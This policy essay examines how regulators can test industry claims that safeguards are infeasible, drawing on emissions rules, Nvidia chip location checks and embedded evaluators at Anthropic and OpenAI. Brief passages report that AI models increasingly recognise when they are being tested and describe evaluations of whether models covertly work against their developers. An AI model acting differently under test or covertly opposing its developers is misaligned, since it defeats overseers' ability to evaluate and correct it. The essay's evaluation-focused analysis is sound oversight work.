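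In *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988), the economist Dennis Yao modelled car regulation as a game played over time, in which the regulator does not know how capable the industry is and judges it partly by results. Carmakers may then hold back on research, because slow progress persuades the regulator that the problem is hard and that later standards should be looser.

Yao's model treats the industry much like a single company, but competition can make research the cheaper choice. Suppose a rival might find the solution, and that if it did, the regulator would tighten the rule for everyone and an unprepared company would have to spend $60 million to catch up. Doing no research would then cost the company $50 million plus the risk of another $60 million, so research is cheaper if the rival's chance of success is above one in three.

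A company's rival may even want a stricter rule. In *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006), Steven Puller modelled competing companies whose inventions influence the standard the regulator sets. A company with a good solution can gain from a tough standard, because the standard raises its competitors' costs more than its own.

A similar case arose in California in 1964. State law required exhaust controls on new cars once a state board had approved two devices. Carmakers said they could not have controls ready before the 1967 model year. In June the board approved four devices, all made by outside companies, which brought the law into force for 1966 models. By the end of the summer, the carmakers had announced that they could meet the 1966 date with their own systems. They may have known this all along, or they may have found a faster way once other companies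 stood to sell parts for their cars. In either case, the 1967 date had reflected the carmakers' plans more than the limits of the technology.

Rivals provide no such check if they agree to go slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial and without admitting the charge, so the case did not establish how much they had held back.

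These models explain why a company might understate what it can do, but they do not show how often companies do so. AI developers differ from 1960s carmakers in that they compete hard and publish a lot of research, but they can still have the same incentive. OpenAI, for example, did not release its working text watermark, and its own survey suggested that users would switch to a rival without one.

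### Predicted and actual costs

Comparing the forecast costs of past rules with their actual costs gives some idea of how far to trust such claims. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000) made this comparison for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, mostly from US federal agencies, whose actual costs somebody had later studied. It counted forecasts within 25% of the actual cost as accurate.

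Forecasts of total cost were too high for about half the rules and too low for only a few. Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost per factory or per ton of pollution removed, were more accurate. They were often about right for ordinary federal rules, with errors in both directions, but consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

The difference between total and unit costs matters for feasibility. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each on equipment, but only 600 install it, at that price. The forecast total was far too high, but the agency was right about how hard the job was. Harrington and colleagues found that many of the forecasting errors arose because some companies did not comply or because agencies misjudged how much pollution there would have been without the rule. In such cases, the benefits were probably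 smaller than forecast too.

Most of these forecasts came from the regulators themselves, so bad faith by industry cannot be the main explanation, although agencies get much of their data from the companies they regulate. Where forecasts of unit costs were too high, the researchers thought unexpected innovation was an important cause. Forecasters cannot price equipment that nobody has invented yet. Agencies also sometimes soften a rule after estimating its cost.

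Luck also affects how accurate cost forecasts turn out to be. Before the US introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide from power stations, forecasts of the permit price ranged from several hundred dollars a ton to about $1,500. In 1996 permits sold for less than $100, partly because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the western states. That change had little to do with whether anyone had been honest about pollution technology.

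Some industry claims of infeasibility have proved badly wrong. In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, proposed a very low limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic that causes a rare liver cancer. Manufacturers said they could not meet it, but they did within a few years. A 1995 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the actual cost at about a quarter of the agency's own forecast.

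All such comparisons are biased because researchers can measure actual costs only for rules that took effect. If an agency drops a rule because it is infeasible, the rule never enters the sample. The studies therefore support some scepticism about cost forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence about how often claims of infeasibility are true.

### Optimists with something to gain

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a safeguard works. If a vendor would make that claim about 95% of good products and 60% of poor ones, a buyer who started at even odds should end up only 61% confident that the product is good.

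Vendors have a motive to overstate how well their products work. Workado, an American company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission said that independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The detector was trained mainly on academic writing, so it may have been more accurate on that, but the company sold it for much wider use.

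Officials can also want a law to work so much that they misjudge the technology. In 2007 Congress required American fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel made from wood, grasses and crop waste, which hardly anyone was producing commercially. The EPA could lower the target each year to match expected production. For 2012 it forecast 8.65 million gallons. The oil companies that complained about feasibility were right, as producers delivered only about 20,000 gallons. In January 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the forecast because the agency had deliberately leaned towards optimism to encourage the industry, although the law required a neutral prediction.

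In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the White House Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 federal rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate costs, and to overestimate benefits even more. An agency that overestimates a rule's benefits can easily approve a safeguard that achieves little.

Advocates often have no money at stake, but they may treat a prototype as a finished product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticizes writing on AI chips for frequently describing all proposals as equally ready. It separates checks that need only ordinary engineering from those that don't yet have even a working prototype. It also rates a check on a chip's location, where both kinds of bias are easy to see.

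### Location checks for exported AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get around the controls by shipping chips through other countries. A location check would help show whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be.

The usual design for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a challenge that only the chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so if a server in Singapore gets the right answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only make it slower. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method needs servers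 near the places where chips should be.

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips as a physicist, said the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts told Reuters the same, and two people with knowledge of Google's operations said Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres.

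Nvidia also objected that such controls would be dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* covers an August 2025 statement in which the company called built-in tracking and disabling features a gift to hackers. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over the possibility that its chips could report their location. Apart from the cost of a new American rule, the company therefore had a commercial reason to deny any such ability, because Chinese customers might not buy chips they thought the US government could track.

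By December Nvidia had built a location check for its AI chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), the company had been demonstrating it privately for some months as an optional software update. Nvidia then announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that it could indicate which country the chips were in.

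The industry's public position hardly changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalls that in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview.

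If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia's admission is much stronger evidence than the association's denial, because it went against the company's interests. But Foster is a sponsor of the bill, he says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and could verify their identity and location for government audits. The tool is free to customers (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress the day after the announcement. The technology had existed for about a year, so the change owed more to political pressure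 than to a new invention.

Nvidia's claim in May 2025 could have meant that nobody could build a location check, which its own product disproved within months. It could also have meant that the company could not track chips whose owners did not cooperate. This second claim is still largely true, because a smuggler will not install an optional update and the new requirement applies to only one type of customer. The 100,000 chips are also a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold for data centres.

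*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software checks as near-term, citing an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, but says that hardware versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. Nvidia's announcement describes a tool that honest customers can use to prove where their chips are, and gives no results against a customer who tries to deceive the tool. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could have a machine in Singapore answer for a chip that is somewhere else.

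Advocates of location checks on chips have been too confident about their feasibility. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, lists "The technology isn't feasible" as a myth and answers that a software update would be enough. That is a good reply to the claim that such a check cannot exist, but it doesn't show whether the check would catch a well-funded smuggler. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a more careful case to Reuters. He said that a check accurate only to the country would still help export officials decide which chips to investigate, because at present they have no idea.

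Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites software experts who thought Nvidia could add the check without weakening its chips' security. Nvidia's warning applies more strongly to a remote off switch for chips than to a check that only reports a chip's location, because an attacker who gained control of the switch could shut down a data centre, whereas the check would give an attacker much less.

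The bill itself makes "potentially infeasible" harder to defend. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which calls for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect and counts periodic inspections as one acceptable method. Nvidia already inspects some customers' sites after delivery, so inspections are clearly possible, though they may be expensive or easy to fool, particularly if the customer knows when they are coming.

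The two sides also disagreed about whether smuggling was widespread enough to justify the effort. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In October 2026 Nvidia said that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion". On 3 December Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A location check would have given both Nvidia and the government better evidence of how much smuggling there was. But it would not reveal who was renting a chip over the internet, so it would not detect a Chinese company using a data centre in Malaysia.

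### Technical arguments as a form of lobbying

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make the broader charge that AI companies use technical arguments and even technical products to shape regulation. They cite Anthropic, which argued in 2024 that the immaturity of AI testing was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California, and OpenAI, which had made a similar point to the US government the year before. They also cite Google, which told the EU that privacy-protecting technologies would make it difficult to show compliance with proposed rules on training data.

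The Google example shows that a company can make a duty infeasible through its own design. If training data never leave users' phones, the developer cannot show them to a regulator. The privacy benefit may be real, and Yew and Judge accept that such technologies can work as advertised. But the company chose the design that created the obstacle, so a regulator can ask whether a different design would have protected privacy and still allowed an audit.

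The charge is weaker against Anthropic. Anthropic was right that tests of AI models were immature in 2024, and they still have serious gaps. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic also said, after California's legislators amended the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which the company would have had little reason to say if it only wanted to block regulation.

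A true premise can support a self-serving conclusion. Immature tests are a reason not to write one particular test into law, but also a reason to make companies report what they find, so that the tests improve. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies that benefit from delay will tend to stress the first risk and campaigners the second, but this does not make either side's technical statements false.

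Engineers inside a company often do know best what is feasible, and this is the best reply to Yew and Judge. They have seen the safeguard fail at full scale or break another part of the product, which an outside researcher with a prototype has not. In 1973, the carmakers were right that they would not meet the full exhaust limits on time, and the EPA was wrong. If regulators dismissed every industry objection as lobbying, they would lose much of their best information.

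But engineers know most about their own company's approach. The first exhaust devices that California approved came from outside the car companies. Engineers also have no special authority on whether a safeguard is worth its cost to the public, and regulators don't usually hear from them directly. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the people working with Foster on the technical questions said that tracking was possible, while the trade association called it "potentially infeasible."

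## Ways for policymakers to test a claim

Officials who doubt a company's claim that a safeguard is infeasible can collect their own evidence instead of arguing about the company's motives. The table compares eight ways to do so.

| Method | What it reveals | Cost | How people can game it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Whether specialists think a method would work | Weeks or months, and some fees | Each side picks friendly experts | Yahoo!'s French visitors |
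| Government-funded trial | How rival products do on the same task | Months, often millions | Testers leave out weak products | Age checks in Australia |
| Standing benchmark | Progress from year to year | Permanent staff and data | Vendors submit a better version than they sell | NIST's face tests |
| Public competition | The best that outsiders can do | A prize and some months | Entrants tune their software to the public test data | Deepfake detection |
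| Compelled disclosure | What the company already knows | Little, given the legal power | The company answers vaguely or stops testing | eSafety's notices to platforms |
| Evaluators inside a company | How the real system behaves | Scarce specialists | The company limits the scope and removes evidence | METR at Anthropic |
| Staged duty with review dates | What industry manages under pressure | Years of partial protection | Companies go slowly before each review | California's electric cars |
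| Firms that already comply | That at least one company can do it | Almost nothing | A firm complies only on paper | LinkedIn's labels |

Expert panels are quick, but they produce opinions, and the three experts in the Yahoo! case disagreed about the same facts. A much larger panel, with members from over 30 countries and international organisations, advised Bengio and colleagues. A panel that size can summarise a whole field but would be a slow way to judge one company's claim about one product.

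Competitions are better at showing what attackers can do, and organisers can keep some of the test data secret. In a deepfake-detection contest that Facebook and its partners ran until 2020, the best score on the public test videos was about 83%, but no entry scored much above 65% on videos the organisers had kept back. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, the winners removed about 96% of the hidden watermarks from pictures with little damage to the images. That contest covered only the watermarks its organisers chose, so a company could still say that its own watermark was harder to remove.

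Disclosure takes little effort because the company has already done the work, but the regulator needs the power to penalise inadequate answers. In 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about how it tackled child abuse material, and formally warned Google for giving generic answers to specific questions. If a company has no results to disclose because it avoided running a test, the regulator can order it to run a specified one.

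A company can design a product to perform better on a benchmark than in ordinary use. For years, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads. A regulator testing a safeguard should therefore also buy the product as a customer would, as the Australian trial's mystery shoppers did.

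### What a readiness level measures

When officials ask how mature a technology is, engineers often answer with a technology readiness level. NASA began developing the scale for these levels in the 1970s, and it now runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 4, they have made the parts work together in a laboratory. At level 7, they have demonstrated a prototype in the setting where people will use it. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real use.

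The scale is useful against a vague "not ready yet", because the company has to say which stage it has reached and what is missing. But it rates a product's maturity, not whether the product achieves a policy's aim. A face scan that thousands of websites already use could be at level 9 and still pass most 15-year-olds as 16. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that policymakers had taken up watermarks, though it was unclear whether current methods would achieve what they wanted.

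A technology readiness rating also applies to only one use. A watermark at level 9 for music files may be at level 4 for phone calls. The scale was developed for space hardware, which has to survive cold and radiation, and it has no step for testing against opponents who adapt when a safeguard works. Officials should therefore ask separately for the error rate, both in ordinary use and under attack.

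### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, which could make claims about feasibility much easier to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or was commercially sensitive. METR would see this information and publish its conclusions.

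*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes fairly generous terms for independent researchers' access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

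METR's main report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out three weeks later under looser terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

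Readers therefore have to take much of the report on trust. A House of Commons committee asked for the full version, and on 4 December Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne MP (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. The same argument applies to a regulator who wants to check a claim of infeasibility.

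In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR had close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for the state. METR has at least shown some independence by disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judges it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

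OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
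|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |

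Transluce stresses that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. In return, Transluce may reveal which requests OpenAI declined, and the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

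Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters particularly for feasibility claims, because an engineer's remark is often the best evidence available. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a safeguard was easy to build, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

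None of these agreements was designed to settle a dispute about watermarks, unlearning or age checks, but such a team could settle some of them if its scope were different. Someone who could read Anthropic's code and question its engineers would probably have needed only days to find out whether the company could limit its text watermark to Europe. An evaluator who works with several companies can also tell whether something one company calls impossible is routine at another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

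Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to audit, because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to remedy this by building each assessment around the developer's stated claims. An infeasibility claim that specifies a standard, a cost and a date suits this design better than a general claim that a model is safe. But the result will convince only people who trust the evaluator, unless the regulator can choose the question and see the evidence. Tests that others can repeat require less trust, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

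### Seven questions, cheapest first

An official who hears that a safeguard is impossible can save money by first asking the questions that take only a letter or phone call to answer.

1. What exactly can nobody do: to what standard, against which opponent, at what cost and by what date?
2. If the safeguard worked perfectly, would it achieve the law's aim?
3. Is the obstacle a proof, an attacker, scale, cost, a conflict with another aim, or unfinished work?
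4. Does anyone already do it, including the same company in another product or country?
5. What do the company's own tests show?
6. What does an independent test show, with the pass mark fixed in advance?
7. Which duty fits the answers, and when will somebody check them again?

The second question comes early because a trial of a safeguard that could not achieve the law's aim wastes everyone's time.

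### A duty to mark AI voices on the phone

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require voice-AI companies to mark the speech they generate for phone calls, so that the recipient's phone can warn that the voice is artificial. A trade association says this is technically infeasible. The bill, the association and the test results in this example are invented, but the phone technology is real.

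The official asks the association for figures. The association responds with a testable claim that, by January 2028, no watermark will be able to flag 90% of AI calls within five seconds on every kind of phone line while wrongly flagging at most one human call in 10,000. It makes no claim about cost. If the association had refused to give figures, the official could have given its claim very little weight until it did.

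Then the official asks ministers what the watermark is for, and they say they want to stop fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice over the phone. But a fraudster can clone a voice with free software that adds no watermark. If 80% of these scam calls are made with such software, even a perfect watermark can expose at most 20% of them. The case for the watermark would be much stronger if police records showed that most fraudsters use commercial voice services.

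The mark suits the more modest aim of telling people when the caller from their bank is a machine. A spoken sentence at the start of the call would achieve much of this on any phone. But some people who have lost their speech make calls with a synthetic copy of their own voice, and a warning could make strangers hang up on them. Engineers can't solve this problem, so the legislature has to decide whether to exempt these callers.

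A traditional phone line carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a watermark at higher frequencies is lost. Mobile networks also compress speech by discarding detail that listeners will hardly miss, and watermarks are usually placed in that detail. Both obstacles are engineering problems. The theorem about determined attackers does not support the association's claim, because a bank that wants to obey the law has no reason to remove the mark. The official would have to reconsider if someone proved that any mark able to survive a phone call must be loud enough to annoy the listener.

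Existing practice offers a partial substitute. Since June 2021, large American phone companies have had to sign the caller's number on the internet-based parts of their networks, so that the receiving company can check whether it was faked. A signed label for artificial voices could travel the same way and appear before the recipient picks up, but it would often be lost when the call crossed older equipment, as the signatures on numbers are. A winning entry in a 2024 Federal Trade Commission contest on voice cloning instead had the microphone certify that the speaker is human, which requires new microphones. OpenAI already watermarks audio, but this doesn't show that the watermark survives a call. If a foreign company were already selling one that did, the official could skip most of the remaining argument. If audits showed that most calls lost their signatures on the way, the label would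 look much less useful.

The official now demands every test that the association's members have run on phone audio. Suppose one member's watermark is detectable in 93% of mobile calls after ten seconds and 70% after five, but in only 20% of calls over old landlines. The association's claim then looks right for detection within five seconds on any line, but not within ten seconds on a mobile. If nobody had run a test, the claim would be a guess. The missing test would count against the company under a law that puts the burden of proof on it, as the EU does for providers that don't follow its code.

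One company's results still need checking, so the official hires a laboratory that sells neither voices nor detectors. Their contract fixes the pass mark before anyone makes a call, at 90% detection within ten seconds and one false warning in 10,000. The second figure determines the size of the test. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human calls, its true error rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as about

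3/n

To show a rate below one in 10,000, the laboratory therefore needs about 30,000 human calls with no false warnings. A smaller test of 1,000 calls with no false warnings would not rule out a rate of three in 1,000. In a country where people make 50 million calls a day, that rate would mean 150,000 false warnings daily, compared with 5,000 at the rate in the contract. The test calls should include strong accents, bad connections and speakerphones, because a detector may work well on clear studio speech and fail on the calls people actually make.

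If the watermark passes on mobiles but fails on landlines, the legislature could immediately require every business that uses an AI voice to give a spoken notice. It could also require a watermark on mobile calls from 2028, at the standard the laboratory measured, while exempting landlines and reviewing the question in 2030. The association would have been right about the demanding version it described, but that version was a poor reason to drop the whole bill. The legislature would have reason to hold the review sooner if a new way of compressing speech destroyed the watermark, or if a rival's watermark worked on landlines.

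### Objections to testing

People who run trials often have a stake in the result. The Age Check Certification Scheme, for example, makes its money certifying age checks, so it stands to gain when governments require them. Officials cannot always avoid such conflicts of interest, because the people who understand a technology tend to work in the industry that sells it. But officials can let opponents name some of the experts, as the French court did, and publish the detailed results, as the Australian trial did.

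Fixing the pass mark before a test prevents anyone from choosing one after seeing what the product can meet. But a minister who badly wants a success can still pick an easy mark in advance. A better protection is to base the mark on the harm, for example on how many false warnings a day the public would tolerate, and to publish the results at several thresholds so that others can apply a stricter one.

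A lack of expertise is harder to fix. The American government could test Fable 5's safeguards because it had specialists at CAISI and the National Security Agency, and few governments have anything similar. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Most regulators cannot match that budget, but they can share tests, since a watermark that fails on a Danish mobile network will probably fail on a similar Portuguese one. They also need persistence more than mathematical skill to answer the first four questions.

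Test results also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Attackers' tools improve at the same speed, so a safeguard that held in one year's test may fail in the next. A safeguard that failed may also have improved since. Every result therefore needs a date and a version number. Open-weight models are the easiest to retest because nobody has to ask permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. A company can change a closed product overnight, so a regulator who wants to repeat a test should include the right to do so in the original order.
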